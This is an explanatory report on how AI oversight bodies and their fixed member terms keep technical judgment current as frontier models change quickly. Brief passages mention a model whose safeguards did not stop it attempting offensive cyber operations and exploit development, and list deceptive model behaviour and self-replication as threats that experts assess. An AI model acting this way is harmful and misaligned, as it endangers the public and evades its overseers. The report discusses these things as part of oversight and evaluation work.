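# How AI oversight bodies keep their technical judgment current when AI models change faster than their members

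## Who oversees advanced AI, and for how long they are appointed

An AI oversight body is a public or intergovernmental organisation that assesses, advises on or regulates advanced artificial intelligence. Such bodies are new. The United States was still filling the top posts of its first testing institute in April 2024. The United Nations General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, and the European Commission appointed another in June. Members of these panels serve for two or three years. Developers release new leading models every few months, so members will have to reach conclusions about models that did not exist when their terms began.

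A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and summarising a contract. A model stops being a frontier model once enough better ones exist, even if it hasn't itself changed. A model generation begins when a release changes what the best models can do enough to warrant a new assessment. Version numbers are a poor guide to when a generation begins, since developers choose them for their own reasons.

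An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can prevent. In July 2026, for example, the British and American government testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations or trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). US congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited the result in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.

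A finding of that sort becomes a technical judgment when an official decision depends on it, as happens under the EU's AI Act. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes two ways a general-purpose model can come to count as a systemic risk, meaning a risk to such things as democratic processes or public and economic security. Either the model reaches a defined level of capability, or the Commission designates it. Its developer then takes on extra duties, such as evaluating the model and assessing its risks. A developer's legal obligations therefore depend on a conclusion about what its model can do. If the Commission underrates the model, the developer escapes duties that the law meant it to have.

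The United States makes a comparable decision under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Several departments develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The label has far fewer consequences than in the EU. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and under the order none of this may be read as a licensing requirement.

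The bodies that make or feed such judgments are of three kinds: expert panels advise, testing institutes run evaluations, and regulators enforce rules.

### Expert panels

The EU Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission lists the panel's main tasks as alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, advising on how to classify and evaluate models, and supporting market surveillance (checks on products already on sale). A separate Advisory Forum represents industry, civil society and academia.

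The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. The panel's founding regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), sets out the procedure. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but at least a simple majority of the panel must vote to issue it, which means 31 people when all 60 seats are full. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. An alert counts as incomplete while the AI Office is waiting for additional information it has requested. If the AI Office decides against any measure, it closes the alert.

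The panel can require the AI Office to consider a problem but not to act on it. It also cannot demand documents from a company itself. The member in charge of a task, whom the regulation calls the rapporteur, needs the backing of at least a third of the panel to ask for the Commission's help in getting them. The AI Office then considers whether the request is necessary and proportionate, with due regard for trade secrets, and may refuse it. If the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task see the material, and only for a limited time.

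The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, outside the military domain. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, requires one summary report a year and allows thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a danger but not tell governments which policy to adopt. Its co-chairs also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution gives the panel no access to unreleased models and no authority over companies or states.

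In the United Nations statement *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that the panel would let all member states take part on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity. The panel is valuable to governments with no testing institute of their own, which have few other places to get an assessment that neither a developer nor a rival government wrote.

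### Testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading AI systems before and after public release. Its researchers ask, for instance, how much a model can help with a cyber attack, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and whether it could carry out AI research or copy itself without human help. The institute also reports its findings to policymakers in Britain and allied countries, funds outside research and publishes some of its testing software. It gets early access to models by collaborating with the companies that develop them. The companies make their own safety decisions, and the institute describes its role in them as support.

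The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and helps industry develop voluntary standards. The classified cyber benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 is a separate process, in which the NSA director decides in consultation with NIST.

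No statute requires a developer to submit a model to CAISI. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) says the office therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies it is supposed to scrutinise.

The centre, now called CAISSI, appears in older documents as the US AI Safety Institute or CAISI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST (2024) announced a leadership team under that name in April 2024. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025), writing the next day, read the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The present name followed President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing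 legal definitions alone for the time being. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated the day after the order, already uses the new name.

Who directs CAISSI's work is also changing. It formally reports to the director of NIST, but in October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. That story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reports that some critics fear political staff might alter or mute the centre's findings. Others quoted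 in it expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

### Regulators

The EU AI Office is the clearest example of a regulator for frontier models. Marcelin notes that it alone enforces the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, which are the products companies build with these models. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency, so its formal demands go out as acts of the Commission.

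Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the Scientific Panel. It can also call on the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that fails to meet its obligations can face a fine. Neither testing institute has comparably broad powers, and a vote of the Scientific Panel can lead to the use of these powers only if the AI Office agrees.

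National regulators play a peripheral role. Each EU country must name a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, evaluate AI systems and impose fines. It may also ask the Scientific Panel for help. Many governments were slow to set this up. The deadline for naming national contact points was August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list had entries for eight of the 27 member states.

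### Terms of appointment

Only members of the two panels have a term of office, meaning a fixed period for which they are appointed. How long employees of the AI Office and the testing institutes stay depends on their contracts, their employers and their own plans.

| Body | Main function | People | Length of appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | Advises the AI Office and national authorities; can issue alerts | 60 experts | 24 months, renewable; appointed 1 June 2026 |
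| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Synthesises research for UN member states | 40 experts | Three years, from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the rules on general-purpose models | Commission employees, including contract staff | No term of office; depends on the employment contract |
| UK AISI | Tests models and advises government | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff | No term of office; depends on the employment contract; the director is interim |
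| CAISSI | Tests models under voluntary agreements | Technical staff and a director | No term of office; an acting director since July 2026 |

The founding regulation sets a two-year term for the EU panel "with the possibility of renewals" and does not limit their number. The chair and vice-chair may renew only once. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the first appointments on 1 June 2026, so the first term runs to mid-2028.

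The UN resolution sets the length of the panel members' term but not its dates, which come from Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. It also allows the General Assembly to reconsider the panel's terms of reference during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, so governments could change the panel's job while its first members are still serving.

The directorship of the American centre has been the least stable of these posts. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The choice lasted only days, though accounts differ on how it ended. The Next Web reported that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, and Khanna also wrote that he was ousted four days into the job. Unnamed sources cited in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former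 Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) said that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose someone else.

The replacement, Chris Fall, started in late April and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a Commerce official as saying the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, also became acting director. The department said in July it would name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November.

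### Model releases since mid-2025

Developers released these models, among others, in the period when governments were setting up the two panels:

- **August 2025:** GPT-5, from OpenAI (United States)
- **November 2025:** Gemini 3, from Google (United States)
- **December 2025:** Mistral Large 3, from Mistral AI (France)
- **16 June 2026:** GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (China)
- **Late July 2026:** Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI (China)

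Not all five were at the frontier. Khanna called Kimi K3 the most complex Chinese model to date, and said Chinese models in general were perhaps three to six months behind the leading American ones. Oversight bodies still have reason to test them. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and run them without the developer's involvement. The American centre assessed both.

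The UN General Assembly created its panel on 26 August 2025, after the release of GPT-5. Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 were also out by the time the panel's members took their seats in February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out fifteen days after the Commission appointed the EU panel, and Kimi K3 came out in the same month that Fall left the American centre.

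## What it means for a technical judgment to be out of date

Every technical judgment rests on evidence from a particular date. Lag is the time between gathering that evidence and making the decision that uses it. If the Commission decides in December how to classify a model and relies on tests from September, the lag is three months. Drift is how fast the subject of the judgment changes. Lag and drift cause harm only in combination, because old evidence about something that never changes is still good, and so is fresh evidence about something that changes quickly.

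A technical judgment is out of date when its subject could have changed enough since the evidence was gathered to call for a different decision. Possible change is enough, because an official who relies on an old finding usually can't know whether it still holds without testing again. Age alone therefore doesn't make a judgment out of date, and a judgment that is out of date may still be correct.

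### Gradual change and thresholds

One measure of drift is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found, using data from 1 September 2026, that the best score had risen by a nearly constant 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by about 6 points a year.

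When change is this steady, the error that comes from staleness is roughly drift multiplied by lag:

error ≈ drift × lag

If the best model improves by 14 points a year, an adviser whose knowledge of it is three months old will underrate it by about 3.5 points, and one whose knowledge is six months old will underrate it by about 7. An oversight body has little influence over how fast models improve, so it must work on keeping its advisers' knowledge up to date.

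The size of the error also depends on the scale used to measure capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of this figure before fitting a trend, because the figure grows exponentially. If task length doubles during the lag, the old estimate is half the true value, and the same lag produces a larger gap in hours as models improve.

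Many official decisions turn on a yes or no, however, and there the size of the error can mislead. Imagine that a regulator drew a line at 165 on the Epoch index. On 1 June 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7, which left a margin of 3.3 points. At 14 points a year, the judgment "no model has crossed the line" could be expected to last 3.3 ÷ 14 of a year, or about twelve weeks. With the line at 163 it would last about five. In general:

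time until a recheck is due ≈ margin ÷ drift

AI capabilities rise in steps, because new abilities arrive with new models. On 10 December 2025 the best score was 153.1. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1. A correct judgment on 10 December that no model exceeded 154 was therefore out of date a day later.

Fresh evidence can still leave a technical judgment uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, so even with no lag, an official could not have said with confidence whether the model was above or below the threshold of 163.

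### The EU panel's calendar

The European Commission opened its search for the 60 members of the AI Scientific Panel on 16 June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). Applications closed on 14 September, and the appointments followed 260 days later. The table lists these dates and those of the UN panel alongside the Epoch index. The last two figures are projections of the trend.

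| Date | Event | Best score at the time | Score on the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2025 | EU call opens | 147.5 (o3-pro) | 148.1 |
| 14 September 2025 | EU applications close | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 151.5 |
| 12 February 2026 | UN panel's term begins | 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 157.4 |
| 1 June 2026 | Commission appoints EU panel | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 161.6 |
| Mid-2028 | EU panel's term ends | | about 190 |
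| 11 February 2029 | UN panel's term ends | | about 200 |

The best score rose by 11.7 points between the closing date and the appointments, slightly more than the trend line's rise of about 10, and six models in turn set a new record. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set another eight days after the Commission announced the panel. If the trend holds, the best score will rise another 28 points during the EU panel's 24 months. The same rate would add 42 points over the UN panel's three years.

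Those distances are large, given that the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart. Recent leaders are much closer together. In Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174. Small differences on the index deserve some caution, because Astra's score is 166 in another Epoch AI publication, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

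The figures for 2028 and 2029 are extrapolations, and the rate of progress has changed before. If it slowed to its earlier 6 points a year, the rise over the EU panel's term would be 12 points instead of 28. Progress could also speed up. Epoch AI's forecast for mid-November 2026 ranged from about 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range.

An average also hides differences between subjects. Lee scored Astra at 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. An adviser on cyber attacks therefore needs to know how fast cyber ability is changing, which the overall index doesn't show. A high score doesn't mean that a model can do a particular job, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index,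 met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

The calculation measures how far the field moves, not what the members fail to learn. A member who studies each new model as it appears is only weeks behind throughout the term, so the 28 points do not make that member's judgment out of date. The full 28 points would apply only to someone who learned nothing after June 2026.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) made "up-to-date" expertise a selection criterion. Applicants had to meet it by September 2025, but the call describes no further check during the term. The Commission may dismiss members who can no longer contribute effectively. That might cover someone whose knowledge is badly outdated, but the call doesn't list outdated knowledge as a separate ground for dismissal.

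### Five things that age at different speeds

To decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate, an official needs to know how the model behaves, whether the tests are any good, what the law requires, and how an attacker might proceed. Someone also needs the skill to run the tests. These kinds of knowledge go out of date at different rates, and an expert can be current in one and years behind in another.

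Some facts about a model stay true indefinitely. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running the same file, so the results of a sound test on the unmodified file stay valid. Facts about a model that runs on the developer's own computers can go out of date, because the developer can change the safeguards around the model or withdraw it. For example, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 after launching it, and later restored access.

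Even test results for the same named model may measure different things. When safeguards flagged a request to Fable 5, evaluators could send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or count the task as a failure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a user would get in practice, including refusals and substitutions. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that requests went to the older model on roughly 8% of its tasks. An official who compares an old result with a new one may mistake a change of method for a change in the model.

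Claims about "the best model" go out of date soonest. Thirteen models held the top score on the Epoch index between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one new leader every seven or eight weeks.

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the leading models once they answer nearly every question correctly, because the scores, though still accurate, no longer show which model is stronger. Epoch AI calls benchmark evaluations "ephemeral" for this reason, and built its index from more than three dozen of them so that it could rely on newer tests as models neared the top score on older ones. An expert who knows last year's tests well may therefore know how to measure differences that no longer matter.

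**Legal thresholds.** A number in a statute stays the same until lawmakers or officials change it, but its practical meaning can shift in the meantime. Under the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities, unless its developer shows otherwise, if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers have since learned to make smaller models more capable. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, scores 129.0 on the Epoch index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released thirteen months later, scores 136.8 with about a twentieth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training computation depends partly on a model's size, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold will tend to become more capable each year.

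Legal scholars call this part of the pacing problem, in which technology speeds up while legislation, regulation and court cases remain slow. Some activities then fall under obsolete rules, and others under no effective rules. The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, when the best score on the index was GPT-4o's 128.8. By the time the Commission appointed the Scientific Panel almost two years later, the best score had risen by 33 points.

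An out-of-date technical judgment is a different fault from an out-of-date law, although the two often occur together. Regulators may apply a good, recently amended law to a model based on an old test, in which case they need new evidence. They may also understand a new model well but lack the legal power to act on it, in which case they need new law. The Commission can partly fill this legal gap by designating individual models, which requires a current judgment about the model but no new law.

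A threat model describes who would cause a harm, by what steps, and what might stop them. It can hold for years and then fail when one of its assumptions stops being true. For example, an analyst might expect developers to catch criminals by monitoring how customers use their models. That works only while the criminals need a model that the developer hosts. In February 2026, the best model scored 156.2 on the Epoch index. By the end of July, anyone could privately run Kimi K3, which scores 157.3. Monitoring customers was therefore a much weaker safeguard by August against any harm that required February's level of general ability.

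Some threat models go out of date because they omit a kind of harm. The Commission's call for experts covered attacks by malicious users, as well as deceptive behaviour by models, self-replication and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI). An expert who had considered only human attackers would have little to say about the last three, even with recent test results.

Running an evaluation is a hands-on skill that takes practice. The tester has to set up software, give the model suitable tools and recognise when a poor result comes from a faulty set-up rather than the model's lack of ability. People can lose this skill even if they read every new paper.

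A laboratory experiment, *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, gives some idea of which skills fade. Paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then repeated the task up to 114 days later. They forgot little of the work that depended on continuous physical control, as riding a bicycle does, but could forget a considerable amount of the procedural work, a category in which the study also includes operating a computer. The loss depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away, but not on how quickly they had learned.

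### How fast organisations lose knowledge

Economists have tried to measure a similar loss across whole organisations. They speak of organisational forgetting when a firm's accumulated experience becomes less useful over time. The usual model treats useful experience as a stock, of which a fixed share survives each period while new work adds to it:

experience now = λ × experience last period + new experience

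Here λ (lambda) is the share that survives. If λ is 1, the firm forgets nothing.

The best-known estimates of how fast organisations lose knowledge concern American shipyards in the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded in 1990 that knowledge there decayed by 15% to 25% a month, according to Hidalgo, quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) returned to the original records in the US National Archives, allowed for changes in the mix of ships, and found far lower rates that "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's range at 3% to 6% a month.

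David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records of individual paramedics in Mississippi to separate knowledge lost because workers left from knowledge lost because those who stayed grew rusty. Shipyard records couldn't distinguish the two. They measured performance by the time from an emergency call to the patient's arrival at hospital, adjusted for factors such as the injury and the location. About 70% of a firm's experience survived from one quarter to the next.

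| Setting | Estimate | Rate of loss | Share left after a year without new experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime shipyards | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 15–25% a month | 3–14% |
| The same shipyards | Thompson, as Hidalgo reports it | 3–6% a month | 48–69% |
| Ambulance firms | David and Brachet | 30% a quarter | about 24% |

David and Brachet attribute about 62% of the ambulance firms' forgetting to staff turnover and the rest to fading skills. A paramedic who stayed kept about 77% of the value of past experience each quarter, but when one left, the firm kept only about 37%.

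Applying any of these rates directly to an AI panel would be rash. Estimates for the shipyards alone range from almost total loss within a year to perhaps none. Ambulance crews also work under time pressure, while a panel has more time to think and can look things up. This difference matters because David and Brachet cite earlier research in which speed faded more readily than accuracy.

The general pattern is more likely to carry over. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and found that forgetting affected the gains. The evidence closest to government comes from research on federal IT projects at 94 US agencies, published in 2025 in the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*. *Organizational Memory Loss* reports that staff turnover significantly disrupted results.

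In shipbuilding, a welder's experience from 1943 would still have been useful in 1944 if the welder remembered it, but an AI evaluator may remember exactly how to test a 2024 model and find that the method no longer works. David and Brachet point out that a firm loses less by replacing an experienced worker when new technology has made old experience obsolete. An AI panel may therefore lose less technical knowledge through turnover than the ambulance figures suggest, although a departing member also takes away knowledge of procedures and people, which goes out of date more slowly.

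### Applying the definition

Lag describes a judgment and the evidence behind it, not a member as a whole, because the same person can be current on one subject and out of date on another. If a panel member still does research, say by testing models for their ability to attack computer networks, their judgments about cyber risk may lag by only a few weeks, even at the end of a two-year term. The same member may know nothing recent about biological weapons. The Commission's call listed eight areas of expertise, from risk assessment to the measurement of computing power, and required candidates to show expertise in only one. Yet all 60 members can vote on a qualified alert, whatever its subject.

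Active researchers can also lack access to the models they need to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it withheld a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, from the public, and independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5. A university scientist could be up to date on public research and still have no first-hand evidence about that model.

A member who left research on appointment will eventually be in a weaker position. The member's conclusions can remain current if colleagues or AI Office staff supply new results, but the ability to tell a good result from a bad one will probably fade first. At the rate David and Brachet found for paramedics who stayed in their jobs, someone who stopped practising would keep about 35% of the value of past experience after a year and 12% after two. At Thompson's lowest estimate, the person would lose nothing. The rate for AI evaluators is unknown, and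 their experience would lose further value as their methods became obsolete.

The technical judgment of people from AI companies starts to go out of date earlier, because the call barred anyone employed by, or under contract to, an AI provider, both at the time of application and throughout the term. A company researcher who resigned in order to apply had therefore been out of the job for at least eight and a half months when appointed. The researcher could still have continued research at a university or non-profit. Most members of the EU panel probably keep other work, because the Commission pays them only for specific tasks that the AI Office requests.

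The hardest case is a correct old judgment that nobody has rechecked. Suppose an expert concluded in September 2025 that no public model could carry out a certain kind of attack unaided, and this was still true in June 2026. The judgment's error is zero, but its lag is almost nine months, and in that time the best score on the Epoch index rose by nearly 12 points. If the models of September 2025 had come close to succeeding, the judgment was out of date by June even though it was true, and an official who relied on it was right by luck. If those models had failed at the first step, and related abilities had barely improved since, the old judgment was still a reasonable basis for a decision.

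This standard sometimes makes officials repeat a test only to confirm what they already believed. Even then, the second test resets the lag to zero and measures the remaining margin again, so officials also learn how soon the next test is due.

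## Why members serve fixed terms, and whether shorter terms would help

Governments set fixed terms for reasons that have little to do with how fast a subject changes, and shorter terms would give up some of the benefits of fixed terms. The case for shorter terms is that a two-year appointment seems too long if knowledge of AI models goes out of date within months.

### What fixed terms are for

A member whom the government can dismiss at any time has a motive to avoid findings the government won't like. A fixed term can remove that motive only if the law also restricts dismissal before the term ends. Otherwise, the term only sets the date by which the member must leave or seek reappointment.

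The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, shows how much the protection of a fixed term depends on limits on dismissal. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms that end in different years, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). For decades a president could dismiss a commissioner only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect of duty, and the Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1935. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. It held that the limit on dismissing FTC commissioners violates the Constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A president can therefore dismiss a commissioner without cause even in the first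 year of a seven-year term.

At an earlier stage of the case, Justice Elena Kagan warned that a president could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. The Federal Reserve has kept its independence so far. The Court voted five to four to let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in her job while lower courts hear her case, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). An American AI regulator built like the FTC probably wouldn't get the same protection.

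Members of the EU Scientific Panel have more protection on paper. Under its regulation establishing the panel, the European Commission may end the terms of members who resign, lose their independence from AI providers or breach confidentiality. An unwelcome finding is not a ground for dismissal. However, the call for applicants includes a vaguer ground, that a member can no longer contribute effectively, which a hostile official could try to stretch.

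The protection is weakest when the term ends. The Commission decides whom to reappoint, and the regulation sets no criteria for when it must reappoint a member or may refuse to. The AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, is part of the Commission, so a member who hopes to stay has some reason to avoid annoying that office. One-year terms would create this pressure twice as often.

Terms also provide continuity. Before reading documents the Commission has obtained from a company, a rapporteur must submit a declaration about their use and a plan for handling them securely. If the rapporteur leaves halfway through, a successor has to repeat those steps and read the material from the beginning.

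A panel needs legitimacy as well as knowledge, and the EU's selection rules reflect this. If suitable candidates apply, the Commission must appoint at least one and at most three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Nationals of those 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the 60 seats, which leaves at most 12 for everyone else. The Commission must also seek gender balance. It therefore can't simply appoint the 60 people who know most about the latest models, and it has to work out the balance again at each new round of appointments.

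New members need time to learn the job, too. A scientist who joins the panel may know how to test a model but not how to persuade 20 colleagues to support a request for company documents, or what makes an alert complete. The panel must also recommend a chair and vice-chair at the start of each term, so with annual terms it would have to do this twice as often.

### The argument for replacing members sooner

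The case for shorter terms rests on four premises:

1. The expertise that an oversight body relies on belongs to its members.
2. That expertise decays while they are in office.
3. Their replacements would know more about current models.
4. Replacing them would cost less than the decay.

If all four hold, shorter terms lead to better technical judgments. For the EU panel, the premise about replacements is the most doubtful.

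Oversight bodies differ in how much of their expertise belongs to their members. The EU panel has no laboratory, and its members may not delegate their responsibilities. But the Commission can give each task to a rapporteur and two contributors, whom it chooses partly for their expertise. Three well-chosen members can write up-to-date advice even if many of the other 57 have fallen behind. The panel can also hold a hearing to gather evidence from outsiders if at least three members ask for one. At a testing institute, the staff have most of the technical knowledge, so a shorter term for the director would not update it.

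Supporters of shorter terms can reply that expertise still matters when the whole panel votes on an alert. Members who haven't worked with a recent model may not recognise a serious warning, however good the three specialists who drafted it are.

Members' technical judgment also may not decay as the premise suggests. Membership is part-time, so a university researcher can go on doing research, and a rapporteur may see company documents that other academics can't. The ban on working for an AI provider does cut members off from the companies, but it would do so under a one-year term as well. Shorter terms therefore help mainly with members who have stopped following the field. Supporters of shorter terms can fairly reply that the Commission has no regular procedure for identifying those members, and that a short term removes them without anyone having to make that judgment.

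The size of the benefit is easy to estimate for the worst case, a member who learned nothing after applications closed. That member's knowledge was about eight and a half months old on the day of appointment. Its average age over the term would be:

two-year term: 8.5 + 12 = 20.5 months

one-year term: 8.5 + 6 = 14.5 months

Halving the term saves six months, during which the Epoch index rises about 7 points at the current trend. The Commission could save the same six months without losing experienced members by appointing people two and a half months after applications close instead of eight and a half. Neither change makes much difference for a member who keeps up with the field.

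Replacements will be more current only if the appointing body selects them quickly and for their current knowledge. The Commission's first selection took 350 days from the opening of the call to the appointments. At that pace, the call for the next panel would have to open 15 days after a panel with one-year terms took office. A second round might go faster, since the Commission now has a procedure and a list of past applicants. But the people who know the newest models best often work for the companies that build them, and they can't join the panel without leaving their jobs.

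The disruption from replacing a member is hard to measure, but some of it is the same however long the new member serves. If a new member needs three months to become fully useful, that takes up an eighth of a two-year term but a quarter of a one-year term. The research on turnover in federal IT projects gives a reason to take this disruption seriously, though it studied employees who ran projects, not advisers who meet occasionally.

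### Evidence from term limits

American state legislatures offer more evidence, because some states limit how long a legislator may serve. In *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, Fouirnaies and Hall studied roughly 6,000 legislators in states with term limits, using records of about 780,000 bills and more than 16 million individual votes. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how legislators' behaviour changed once they were barred from seeking re-election with how it changed among legislators not yet barred.

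Legislators who could no longer run again sponsored fewer bills, did less productive committee work and missed more votes. The effects were largest among those who never sought any office again and were concentrated in states that pay legislators well. In four states with estimates of what each bill would cost, Fouirnaies and Hall also found no evidence that being free from the next election made legislators more careful with public money.

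The study measures legislators' effort, so it can't show whether long-serving members understand new subjects less well. It does point to a difficulty with short terms. If the Commission could not renew members, they would have no reason to please it, but they might work less hard as their terms ended. The possibility of renewal would give them a reason to keep working hard, but also a reason to please the Commission. The loss of effort may be smaller on the EU panel than in a legislature, since members are paid only for specific tasks and few depend on the position for a living.

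Frequent turnover may also shift power to the people who stay. *Legislative Term Limits and Ideological Representation* surveys research in which term limits increased the perceived influence of interest groups and the executive branch, though it notes that some scholars dispute the wider case against limits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that limits had not strengthened interest groups, state bureaucracies or legislative staff. These findings don't completely contradict each other, because people can believe that lobbyists have gained influence when they haven't.

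On the EU panel, the secretariat's staff stay when members leave. The AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own science service. If members left every year, new members would probably rely more on the secretariat to learn about the panel's earlier work. Its staff might well know the newest models better than the members do, so the panel's advice could become more current but less independent.

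### Rapid turnover at the American centre

The American testing centre is a harder case, because its leaders changed far faster than any reformer would propose. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, shortly after the director of NIST had left, and Fortune (2025) reported that neither organisation had a permanent leader. Between April and July 2026, the centre's top job passed from Collin Burns to Chris Fall to Arvind Raman.

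The government replaced someone who had recently worked at frontier companies with two experienced science administrators, who were not obviously more current. Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, as Mitchell reported. Raman was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he became director of NIST, according to NIST (2026), and he took on the centre while still new to that job. But a director doesn't have to run tests personally, and past jobs are weak evidence of what Fall or Raman knew about the latest models.

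MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House removed Burns over his past work at Anthropic. If so, the background that made his knowledge current is also why he lost the job. EU rules create a milder form of this conflict by barring current company employees but allowing former ones.

The centre's testing nevertheless stayed quick. The centre, then called CAISI, evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after that model's release (CAISI, 2026). The assessment was specific enough to match the model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

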